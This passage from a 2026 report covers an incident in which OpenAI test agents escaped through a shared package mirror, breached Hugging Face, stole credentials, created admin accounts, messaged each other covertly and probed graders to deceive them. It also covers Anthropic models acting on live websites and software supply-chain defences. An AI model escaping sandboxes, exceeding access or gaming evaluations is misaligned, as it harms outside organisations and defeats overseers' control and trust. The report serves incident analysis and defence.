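The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI's next internal alert came on July 19, when its security tool detected unusual activity by accounts associated with the mirror. The alert concerned a new attack on OpenAI's own systems, and nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored credentials, including some belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert. The agents had regained control of the mirror partly with material left there by earlier runs, so stopping a run did not undo everything its agents had done.

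On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and they disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They blocked ExploitGym completely, initially cut off all outbound network access from the research containers, and later removed Artifactory from that environment. They also found that agents had replaced a trusted test image in the mirror's cache with an altered one. OpenAI found no evidence that another job had used the altered image. If one had, the attack would have spread through the mirror to a test with no other connection to the original agents.

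OpenAI also had to find every copy of the model mainly responsible for the intrusion, an experimental one that it never intended to release. By July 23, staff had reported that all jobs using that family of models were shut down. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives, but on July 29 staff found another checkpoint from the same family in light use.

JFrog has since released fixes. Its release notes list eight flaws credited to OpenAI, according to Willison (2026). Other laboratories that use Artifactory should therefore check which version they run.

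### How the two companies' accounts differ

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. In its first public account, on July 16, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but did not know which model the system used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an openly available model. The main model was in fact internal to OpenAI, which had turned off the safeguards.

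OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and told Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion, and had found the name of OpenAI's mirror in its own records. OpenAI announced on July 21 that it was responsible for the breach.

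The companies describe the damage differently, mainly because they wrote at different times and had different evidence. Hugging Face's first account, based on more than 17,000 logged events, reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI's report, published six weeks later, also draws on the agents' own records. It says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and stole credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system.

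The two companies' accounts of tampering are compatible. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published packages and container images were clean. OpenAI reports that agents changed a private code repository and proposed a change to the software that never became part of a release. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published after OpenAI had come forward, gives a more detailed technical account from the victim's side.

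METR's review, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, disagrees with OpenAI's report about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the test. METR read their written reasoning and concluded that they could already produce the required answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could deceive it. METR's explanation is fairly convincing because it examined about 1,300 transcripts. But its review covered mostly July 7 to 13 and excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the account of the earlier warnings and the later response comes from OpenAI alone.

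### What earlier training runs had taught the model

In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, but now also attributes the intrusion to models' use of unacceptable strategies on hard tasks. Some of that behavior developed during training, when agents had access to the same kind of shared mirror.

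In May, OpenAI accidentally gave some agents training tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. One agent left a note in the mirror asking whether another had the missing file, and others found the notes and added their own. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports, based on a talk by OpenAI, that the company began training a new, "highly persistent" model on June 11. That model also had access to the mirror and could benefit from messages left by earlier models.

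If an agent completes a training task by using a service in an unauthorized way and the grader accepts the result, reinforcement learning strengthens that behavior too. OpenAI later reviewed the written reasoning from one of the runs that produced the experimental model and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks as training continued. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

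This would explain why cleaning the mirror in early July had so little effect. Deleting the messages did not change the model's weights, and within days its agents had set up a new message exchange on the rebuilt mirror. OpenAI's evidence is not enough to determine how much of this behavior came from the mirror, because the company had also trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate through an official tool. It thinks the improvised communication grew partly out of that training. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part in the intrusion.

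An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives better evidence that flawed training can cause such behavior. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic had chosen the environments for their flaws, and another language model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

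Impossible tasks made matters worse during testing as well. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the problem as "difficult tasks without a safe exit". Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they give it to a model.

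### Which of OpenAI's repairs are complete

OpenAI's August 26 report describes both finished and unfinished work under "Changes made". The table separates the two based on the wording of each item.

| Measure | Status on August 26, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Remove Artifactory from the research container environment | Complete |
| Delete private links between that environment and the web cache | Complete |
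| Run high-risk model code in virtual machines, which separate it more strongly from the host than containers do | In force |
| Deny high-risk runs any direct or indirect internet access, except to a cached service that specific work requires | In force |
| Put two independent layers of network isolation around those runs | In force |
| Limit outbound connections from all research clusters to approved destinations | In progress |
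| Isolate, restrict or replace the remaining supporting services | In progress |
| Monitor models' written reasoning and actions | In force for frontier models' reinforcement learning and evaluations; OpenAI is extending it to all work with tools |
| Alert staff at any hour about the most severe cases | In force |
| Stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert | In development |
| Test the research environment regularly with OpenAI's own models | First assessments under way; tools in development |
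| Set company-wide rules for escalating dangerous model behavior | In development |

The unfinished work on supporting services matters most for this kind of failure, because a model could still get out through another shared service after one mirror is removed. METR did not review the planned repairs, so their status is as reported by OpenAI.

OpenAI also expects staff to pause suspicious activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the mistake of June 27 more directly than faster alerts would, because the staff on duty already had a genuine alert and knew where the activity came from. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, but this is a fairly easy test because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident.

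Clearer instructions may help too. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software used in its coding product could cut attacks on outside infrastructure to less than 1% of their previous rate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt the agents received in July, so outsiders can't judge how clearly it set limits. A laboratory should treat instructions as an extra safeguard, because a sandbox also has to contain a model that ignores them.

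### Anthropic's suspension of live internet access

OpenAI's tests had no direct internet connection, but some tests of Anthropic's models did, either by mistake or by design. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

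Anthropic found three of these cases in a search of about 141,000 transcripts. It discovered the fourth in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed, and then searched roughly 481 million transcripts without finding another case of similar or greater severity. A laboratory may therefore struggle to establish even which of its past tests had internet access. Anthropic now asks testers to verify a sandbox's isolation before every evaluation.

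UK AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this was standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations.

In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It asked testers to run cybersecurity evaluations offline by default but allowed exceptions for tests that needed the internet. It also began running its own evaluations with a monitor that can block an attempted escape and end the task.

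On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form and worked around data access restrictions. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

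This goes further than the August guidance, which covered only cybersecurity tests. It makes sense even though the harm was small, because a monitor may not reliably distinguish a harmful form submission from an ordinary one, and a website can't always undo the result. But it also prevents Anthropic from testing internally how a model behaves on the live web. Saved copies of websites can replace some of these tests, but they may not respond to a model's actions as the real sites would.

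The suspension would not have prevented OpenAI's incident, because the models there got around an existing restriction. Offline evaluations at Anthropic still need supporting services, and a model could get out through any of them that can reach the internet. The suspension also doesn't cover Anthropic staff's use of Claude, which was another source of the October cases.

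## What signatures and build records prove

During the July 2026 incident, agents replaced a trusted test image in OpenAI's package mirror with an altered one. Staff can catch a swap like this if they have a reliable record of what the original contained. Software developers already keep such records for packages, and a laboratory can use much of the same method for models and test results. But a package with a genuine record can still be malicious, as several were in 2026.

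### Hashes, signatures and provenance

SHA-256, the most common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different number. An attacker would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ altered versions of a file to find one with the same hash as the original, which no computer can do. A matching hash therefore shows that two files are identical. The check is useful only if the expected hash came from a place the attacker couldn't change.

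A digital signature protects the expected hash. The signer keeps a private key secret and lets anyone have the matching public key. A program combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a holder of the private key signed that exact hash.

According to SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, an industry framework), a bare signature might mean that the signer produced the file or that the file is fit for some purpose, so the signer and the user have to agree on the meaning separately. An attestation is a signed statement that makes the meaning explicit. In SLSA, provenance is an attestation that lists a file's hash, the source code it came from, the platform that built it, and the instructions and inputs for the build.

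### Checking one package

On June 1, 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages. One was version 3.6.1 of @redhat-cloud-services/types. npm has removed it, but its provenance is still in a public log, and BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) describes the contents. A developer who downloaded the package that day could have checked it as follows:

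1. Calculate the file's hash and compare it with the one in the provenance. They match, so the provenance belongs to this file.
2. Check the signature. It is valid, and the certificate identifies a workflow on GitHub.
3. Compare the build platform with the expected one. It is GitHub's own, as it should be.
4. Compare the source repository. It is RedHatInsights/frontend-components, the genuine one.
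5. Compare the workflow file. It is ci.yaml, the same name as the real release workflow.
6. Compare the branch. It is "oidc-61fff775", a name nobody would expect for a release. The developer should reject the package.

Every entry in the provenance was true. The branch had existed for about a second before the attacker deleted it. BoostSecurity notes that people who check provenance usually look only for the expected repository, so they would have stopped at step 4 and installed the malware.

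### Where the parts come from

The in-toto framework provides a standard format for attestations, which SLSA recommends. Each attestation has a subject (the file's name and hash), a type, and a statement. In-toto's maintainers stress that the project also defines how to verify a whole series of steps, such as a review, a test and a build.

Sigstore supplies keyless signatures, like those LiteLLM adopted in November. A workflow proves its identity to Sigstore with a token from GitHub, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the attestation. Sigstore then adds an entry to a public log that nobody can edit without detection. The log let investigators read the Red Hat provenance even after npm had deleted the packages.

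Trusted publishing controls who may upload a package. The maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may publish it. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token, and npm exchanges the token for a publishing credential that expires within minutes. Since July 2025, npm has also attached provenance automatically to packages published this way, unless the maintainer opts out, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025).

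Trusted publishing determines whether the registry accepts an upload. Users can then check the provenance to find out where the upload came from. The Red Hat packages passed the registry's check, and their provenance could have exposed them, but only to someone who read it.

### The levels of SLSA

The current version, SLSA 1.2, has two tracks. The build track grades how well a platform protects and records the process that turns source code into a package. The source track, new in this version, grades how an organization controls changes to the code. SLSA's *Build* and SLSA's *Source* set out these requirements:

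| Level | Main requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build 0 | None | Nothing |
| Build 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong revision |
| Build 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| Build 3 | The platform isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build, including by insiders |
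| Source 1 | The code is in a version control system | Confusion about which revision someone used |
| Source 2 | The system preserves the history and issues a record of each change | Rewritten history and false attribution |
| Source 3 | The system continuously enforces the organization's own rules on protected branches | Skipped tests and other required checks |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on a protected branch | A single insider or stolen account |

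At SLSA's Source Level 3, if someone turns a rule off and adds a revision, the organization can no longer claim unbroken enforcement and has to restart the claim from a later revision. A user of the software could then see the gap. That would have been useful in the October LiteLLM attack, where an owner's token was enough to turn off the restrictions on the release process. But SLSA advises users not to accept claims of unbroken enforcement unless they trust the platform to restrain its own administrators.

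Under SLSA's Source Level 4, a change written by a coding agent needs approval from two people, because SLSA defines a "trusted person" as a human. The requirements let an organization permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review, but SLSA's guide to threats recommends reviewing robots' changes like any others. Laboratories should follow the guide, because a trusted robot is supposed to be automation that no one can influence alone, and a coding agent that reads issues and web pages doesn't meet that description.

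### The threats SLSA covers

SLSA labels the threats to a package from A to I, in the order in which they arise. The table sorts them by stage.

| Stage | Threat | Past example | What SLSA offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A. The producer is malicious | SpySheriff, malware sold as anti-spyware | No direct protection |
| Source | B. Someone submits a harmful change | A contractor for SushiSwap redirected cryptocurrency | Two-person review |
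| Source | C. An attacker takes over the code repository's system | Attackers added two changes to PHP through its own server | A better-protected system |
| Build | D. The build uses the wrong source or settings | The Great Suspender's new version didn't come from its public source | Provenance that users can compare with the expected source |
| Build | E. An attacker tampers with the build | SolarWinds' build platform inserted malicious code | Build Levels 2 and 3 |
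| Publication | F. An attacker uploads a different file | Codecov's attacker used leaked credentials | Missing or incorrect provenance exposes the file |
| Publication | G. A registry or mirror supplies a different file | A researcher ran mirrors that could have done so | The same check, made by the person who downloads the file |
| Use | H. A user chooses the wrong package | An imitation of Browserify | Little help with similar names |
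| Use | I. A user runs the software unsafely | Default passwords left in place | No protection |

A SLSA level applies to one package and not to its dependencies. A program built at Level 3 may include a library that has no provenance, and the program's own record will still be valid. Users can check each dependency separately, but a typical AI project has too many to check by hand. SLSA's *Current activities* describes draft tracks for dependencies and for the machines that run builds, but neither is part of the standard yet.

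To defend against threats D, F and G, someone has to decide which facts about a build are acceptable and compare them with the facts recorded in its provenance. SLSA gives an unofficial branch as an example of threat D, and its solution is to reject any package whose revision doesn't come from an expected branch. The framework therefore covered the Red Hat attack, but nobody had checked the provenance against an expected branch.

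### Malicious packages with genuine provenance

Three weeks before the Red Hat attack, a May wave of the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign had already produced the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance, according to Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks. These were the TanStack packages, whose malware also reached OpenAI. Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm supply chain attack that hit 170 packages* (2026) counts 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, which came from two workflow runs six minutes apart.

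At Red Hat, the attacker used a maintainer's account. Direct changes to the main branch were blocked, so the attacker created temporary branches, each containing a counterfeit workflow with the right file name. The nine branches that BoostSecurity recovered lasted between 1 and 73 seconds. npm accepted the packages because it checked the organization, the repository and the workflow's file name, but not the branch or the workflow's contents. PyPI's version of trusted publishing has the same limitation.

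A maintainer can close this gap with a GitHub environment, a setting that allows a workflow to publish only from chosen branches. BoostSecurity infers that Red Hat hadn't required one, since publishing from arbitrary branches worked. The security researcher Adnan Khan told the company that trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token". PATs are personal access tokens, which let a program act as a GitHub user. Khan is right that anyone who can add a branch may be able to publish, but his comparison is a little harsh because a short-lived publishing credential is still harder to steal and reuse.

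The worm release of August 28 is more troubling because the attacker had no access to the project. Sharma (2026), in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow*, describes a release workflow that started whenever someone commented "npm publish" on a pull request (a proposed change to the code), without checking who had written the comment. The maintainers had probably meant it as a convenient way to publish test versions.

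The attacker opened two pull requests and commented on them. The workflow, which had permission to request npm credentials, fetched the attacker's code, installed its dependencies and published the result. Within about 20 minutes, ten malicious versions were on npm, eight of them numbered like stable releases. The package has roughly 150,000 weekly downloads, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud hits openapi-react-query-codegen*. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* reports that the malware collected credentials and could republish itself through npm, RubyGems (the Ruby registry) and PyPI.

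The provenance correctly identified the project's repository and its real release workflow. Checking the branch might not have helped this time, because GitHub runs comment-triggered workflows from the project's default branch, even if they then fetch code from elsewhere. A stricter check could have looked at the event that triggered the run, which Sigstore's certificates also record, and refused stable releases triggered by a comment. Even a crude size check would have worked, because version 0.5.4 was about 136 times the size of version 0.5.3.

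Attackers have continued to use this method. In September, the security company CloudSEK linked a campaign called GHAPPIER to another compromised npm package with valid provenance (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*).

In all these cases, the provenance correctly recorded where the package came from, but it could not show whether the code was harmless or whether the person who started the build was authorized to do so. The same was true of LiteLLM's malicious October release, which the project's own pipeline signed.

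### A trusted repository that changed hands

A flaw in npm's trusted publishing, made public in October 2026, weakened even the link between a package and its repository. GitHub identifies a repository by a name, such as "owner/project", and by a number that stays the same if the owner renames or transfers the repository. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GitHub included the number in its identity tokens, but npm relied on the name.

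If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, the old name could become available. An attacker could register it, add a workflow with the expected file name and publish a new version of the maintainer's package. The Bloom Security researchers who found the flaw carried out the whole attack on their own package. The resulting release had valid provenance pointing to the attacker's repository, which now had the trusted name.

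Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with over a million downloads a month in total, or several hundred each on average. Most were obscure, but important software can still depend on obscure packages. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom stopped a customer's AI agent from installing one of them. Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw before it became public.

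The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the attack worked only if the trusted repository had never published a version of the package, because the first successful release tied the package to the repository's permanent number. The vulnerable maintainers had therefore set up trusted publishing but not used it, or had moved the project before first using it.

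Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on October 2. A new trusted publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it. npm also rejects identity tokens from workflows triggered by a comment, which blocks the method the August attacker used. Zorz notes that GitHub hasn't made clear whether packages published before the change received the same permanent binding.

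### Attacks that provenance can still catch

Many attackers don't control a release pipeline. Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* describes a campaign that reached at least 384 packages and 1,136 malicious versions. After the first wave, it typically spread through stolen npm tokens, and the new versions had no provenance. A laboratory's package mirror could block such a version if the package's earlier versions had provenance. The March release of LiteLLM also bypassed the project's pipeline, so the same check could have caught it if LiteLLM had already been publishing provenance.

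A mirror should therefore compare the repository's permanent ID, the workflow, the branch and the triggering event with those of earlier releases, and hold the package for review if any of them has changed. Legitimate projects also change their release processes, so someone has to handle the false alarms.

With staged publishing, npm holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) reports that maintainers can now approve a held version only after a malware scan finishes. BoostSecurity believes staged publishing would have stopped the automated Red Hat releases. But few maintainers are likely to turn it on, and an attacker who still controls a maintainer's laptop might also be able to capture the approval.

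### Signing models and datasets

A model usually consists of many files, so it makes sense to sign a list of them. Suppose H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. The laboratory calculates

M = H(name₁ ‖ H(file₁) ‖ name₂ ‖ H(file₂) ‖ …)

and signs M. Changing, adding or removing any listed file changes M. The Open Source Security Foundation, which hosts SLSA, publishes a tool that signs models in this way and can use Sigstore. The list must include the configuration, chat template and wrapper as well as the weights.

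A signed list shows that the files haven't changed since someone signed them. To show how the weights were produced, a laboratory also needs provenance for the training run. The training script and settings take the place of the build instructions, the starting checkpoint and datasets are the inputs, and the new checkpoint is the output. By analogy with Build Level 3, the cluster's control software should write and sign the provenance, and code inside the training job should not be able to access the signing key.

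Training provenance is weaker than build provenance in one respect. SLSA acknowledges that a build can be recorded as the producer of any file it copies from its input to its output. This does little harm in ordinary software, because the user also checks the source, but a training job could load weights from somewhere else, save them as its own result and receive valid provenance for them. Repeating the run wouldn't show whether this had happened, because the weights differ each time, so a laboratory would need to review the script and restrict the job's network access.

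A hash detects examples that were added, deleted or altered after a dataset was signed, but not poisoned examples that were already in it. If the dataset is a list of web addresses, the pages can change while the list stays the same, so the laboratory should hash the downloaded contents.

Shared caches should get the same treatment. SLSA describes a threat in which an attacker puts a malicious file in a build cache for a later build to use. It calls for either a cache that only the platform can write to or separate provenance for each entry. The agents replaced OpenAI's test image in an attack of this type.

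### Attestations from protected hardware

All these records depend on the machine that signs them, because an administrator who controls that machine can make it sign a false statement. Some processors reduce this risk with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator can't normally read or change. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. SLSA's draft track for build machines would use this feature to compare a machine's starting state with known good values.

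A laboratory could run an evaluation the same way. An outside auditor could then confirm which model and harness had run without seeing the weights or trusting the laboratory's administrators. The auditor would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer. The measurement also covers only what was loaded at the start, so it would not reveal anything that a flaw in the harness allowed to happen afterwards.

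For a large model, hardware protection has to cover the GPUs as well as the main processor, and encrypting the data that passes between them slows the test. Staff also lose some of their usual ways of debugging a failed run. The slowdown depends on how much data a test moves, so a laboratory should measure it on its own evaluations before requiring protected hardware for all of them. Protected hardware makes most sense for the few tests whose results outsiders must be able to trust.

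### A signed evaluation record

Consider again the test in which a model solves 24 of 100 dangerous tasks, and the laboratory adds safeguards at 20. A record of that evaluation could contain the following entries:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Run | A number issued before the test began, with the start and end times |
| Model | The hash M of all the model's files |
| Harness | A hash of the harness, the grader and their installed packages |
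| Tasks | A hash of the 100 tasks and their expected answers |
| Container | The hash of the sandbox image, not its tag |
| Settings | Attempts per task, time limits, available tools and the treatment of crashes |
| Log | A hash of every answer, test output and crash |
| Result | 24 passes and 76 failures |

This record should come from a service that runs outside the harness and that the model being tested can't access. The service should calculate the hashes from the files the machines load, instead of copying them from a settings file. It should sign the record as soon as grading ends, before anyone has a reason to change the result.

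The release gate then checks the signature, compares the harness, tasks, container and settings with an approved list, and recalculates the score from the log. It also hashes the model that is about to be released. This would detect several kinds of substitution:

| Change | What the release gate would find |
|---|---|
| Someone releases a different checkpoint or chat template | The model's hash doesn't match |
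| Someone edits the grader before the test | The harness isn't on the approved list |
| Someone replaces hard tasks with easy ones | The tasks' hash doesn't match |
| Someone moves the container's tag to another image | The container's hash doesn't match |
| Someone changes five passes to failures after the test | The log's hash doesn't match |
| Someone presents an older model's record | The model's hash doesn't match |

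Compressing or compiling the model after the test also changes its hash, so the gate would reject the converted version until staff had tested it too.

A signed record can be valid even when the evaluation result is wrong. If the approved grader accepts a wrong answer, the signature covers that mistake too. If a model fails on purpose, the log accurately records scores that understate its ability. A backdoor stays hidden if none of the tasks contains its trigger.

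Staff could also run the test several times and submit the most convenient record. The run number is meant to prevent this. If the service enters each number in a log that nobody can edit, the gate can require the results of every run, including those that someone stopped early.

If the harness reaches the model through a gateway, the harness has only the model's name to put in the model entry, and the gateway could send the questions to a different model. So the server that loads the weights has to calculate M and sign its own statement, which the record should include.

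The easiest attack may be to change the approved list. SLSA lists this as a separate threat and recommends that two people authorize every change to the expected values. A laboratory should apply the same rule to the threshold of 20, because an attacker who can raise it to 25 doesn't need to falsify the record.

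## Limiting what a compromised tool can reach

Several malicious packages of 2026 had valid signatures and accurate build records, so a laboratory should assume that one will eventually get through. The attacker must then complete several more steps, and a control at any of them can stop the attack or reduce the damage. With the October release of LiteLLM, a machine had to install version 1.107.0, Python had to start for the hidden code to run, and the code had to find credentials and send them to an outside server. The attacker could then use the credentials, perhaps to publish another malicious release.

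### Lock files and mirrors

A project usually specifies its dependencies loosely, for example as any version of LiteLLM from 1.100 onward, and the installer picks the newest version that fits. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package, including transitive dependencies, so the installer no longer chooses. A project locked to LiteLLM 1.106.2, which Singh lists as clean, would have kept installing that version during the attack.

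A lock file protects only against changes made after it was written. If a developer had updated the file while version 1.107.0 was on PyPI, the new file would have contained the malicious version with its correct hash. Tools that fetch packages on their own may also ignore a project's lock file, and the March malware reached its discoverer through a plugin in his editor. For containers, Cornelißen similarly recommends requesting an image by its hash instead of a tag such as "latest", which pointed to a malicious image on October 21. The main drawback of lock files is upkeep, because someone has to update the locked versions and test the result, or the project will accumulate known vulnerabilities.

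A package mirror can apply one policy to every machine. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) recommends using a mirror that supplies only approved packages and versions, and blocking direct connections to the public registries. If OpenAI had enforced its new package rules through a mirror, it would not have depended on each employee's device settings when the TanStack malware arrived. The mirror fails if it keeps supplying a malicious version that the public registry has removed, or if an attacker takes it over. Researchers who need an unusual library also have to wait for somebody to approve it.

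### Waiting before installing a new release

The mirror can also hold back every new version for a fixed time, which is called a dependency cooldown. The laboratory never installs a malicious release if this delay is longer than the exposure window, the time between the release's publication and its removal.

PyPI offered LiteLLM 1.107.0 for 1 hour and 44 minutes on October 21. A mirror with a one-day delay would not have supplied it before 11:39 UTC on October 22, more than 22 hours after PyPI had quarantined it. Even a three-hour delay would have been long enough to keep the release out. The malicious container images came from other registries, so keeping them out would have required a separate delay on those registries.

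William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in November 2025, examined ten supply-chain attacks. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that eight of them had windows of less than a week, which supports a seven-day delay better than a one-day delay. The 2026 PyPI attacks described earlier make a stronger case for one day, since the window was about two and a half hours for LiteLLM in March and under four hours for telnyx. These figures leave out malicious releases that nobody has noticed, so a week's delay would probably stop less than 80% of all attacks.

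A delay based on a version's publication date can also miss a file that changes after that date. The attackers who compromised Trivy moved old version tags to new code, and the attacker at Cursor replaced cached copies of Claude Code extensions without changing their version numbers. Checking against previously recorded hashes would have exposed both changes.

Support for delays varies between installers. npm added a minimum release age in February 2026. As of March, according to Willison, pip could exclude packages published after a fixed date but could not apply a rolling delay, so developers had to run a scheduled job to keep updating the date. A mirror that enforces the delay makes this workaround unnecessary.

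### Whether delay works if everyone waits

Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, accepts that most attacks are discovered within a few days and that a short wait helps whoever does it, but objects that somebody else has to install the release first and suffer the consequences. If everyone waited a week, the malware might go unnoticed for a week longer. insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, is harsher and agrees with Woodruff only that cooldowns are easy.

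The usual reply is that security companies and researchers examine new packages without waiting for a victim. The two LiteLLM attacks give this mixed support. In March, Callum McMahon discovered the malware after it crashed his machine. Willison (2026) describes how McMahon then used Claude to confirm the finding on a fresh download in an isolated container, a check that a researcher could have run without first becoming a victim. In October, a researcher at Upwind reported the release within half an hour, apparently without a crash to draw attention to it. This supports the reply, but less so if Upwind noticed the malware on a customer's machine, because that customer would already have been a victim.

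Datadog points out that its own scanner and similar tools find malware only if they have rules for the signs that a particular attacker leaves. Comparing a release with its public source code doesn't need such rules. When Singh did this for LiteLLM 1.107.0, he found an added instruction to include a folder that did not exist in the public repository. He also found edits to four other files, but these were harmless and appeared in genuine releases too. An automatic comparison would therefore raise false alarms unless someone configured it to ignore the normal differences.

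The objection matters little for a single laboratory at present, because PyPI's figures for the March attack show that many people still install releases immediately. It would matter more if delays became universal. Attackers could also write malware that stays inactive for longer than the usual delay, so that early users and some scanners would miss it. A large laboratory can help detect malware by installing new releases on an isolated machine with fake credentials and watching for any attempt to read or send them.

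Waiting also helps only if the registry acts. During the March attack, FutureSearch reported that the project owner's account had closed the public warning on GitHub and that hundreds of bots had flooded the discussion. It concluded that attackers had very likely taken over the owner's account. Waiting would not have helped if PyPI had relied on the project to confirm the problem.

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that cooldowns "can buy time" but "cannot create trust". The company prefers a repository firewall, which holds suspicious releases and lets the others through. Sonatype sells such a product. A firewall stops only the malicious releases it detects, so a laboratory can also use a cooldown to protect against those it misses.

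### Urgent security fixes

Delaying an update is dangerous when it repairs a flaw that attackers already know about. Somebody attacked the marimo notebook program less than ten hours after its flaw became public. If the fix came out with the announcement, a laboratory with a strict one-day delay would have remained vulnerable for another 14 hours. Waiting also doesn't protect against ordinary programming flaws, which Datadog notes can remain in a package long after the waiting period ends.

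LiteLLM (2026) argues that attackers with AI agents can use a public security patch to design an attack before users have had time to upgrade. It therefore announced a private registry in October that will supply fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before their public release. The registry helps those who have access, provided no attacker is among them, but it also gives attackers another possible channel for distributing malware.

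A laboratory needs an exception for urgent fixes, but attackers can label a malicious release as urgent. Staff should confirm the vulnerability through a source other than the package's publisher, read the changes between the two versions, and install the fix first on the machines that need it. In the meantime, they can often turn off the vulnerable function or close its port. This work takes an engineer's time at short notice, so the laboratory should reserve the exception for flaws that an attacker could reach.

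### Keeping untrusted code away from valuable machines

Some malware runs through installation scripts, which developers can turn off. Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* warns that doing so breaks packages that need to build or download something during installation, and doesn't stop code that runs later. Trent suggests allowing scripts only for packages that need them. Turning off installation scripts would not have stopped the LiteLLM releases, which did not rely on them.

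The laboratory should run new packages, outside models and agents' code somewhere that contains nothing worth stealing. The available environments differ in how well they isolate code from the host machine. A container shares the host's kernel, the central part of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and to reach the host, an attacker usually also has to break the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart.

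| Arrangement | What separates it from valuable systems | How staff can undo the separation | Working cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The shared kernel's restrictions | They give it the developer's files or control of other containers | Low |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and the simulated devices | They share folders or credentials with the host | More memory, slower starts, extra setup for GPUs |
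| Separate physical machine | The network controls between the machines | They log in to both machines with the same powerful account | Additional hardware and maintenance |

Containers are adequate for software that the laboratory has reviewed, but a virtual machine is better for code that a model writes during a hacking test. OpenAI now requires one for high-risk model code. Neither protects against an unsafe shared service. OpenAI's agents escaped through a package mirror that they could also have used from inside a virtual machine.

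### Credentials that expire and permit little

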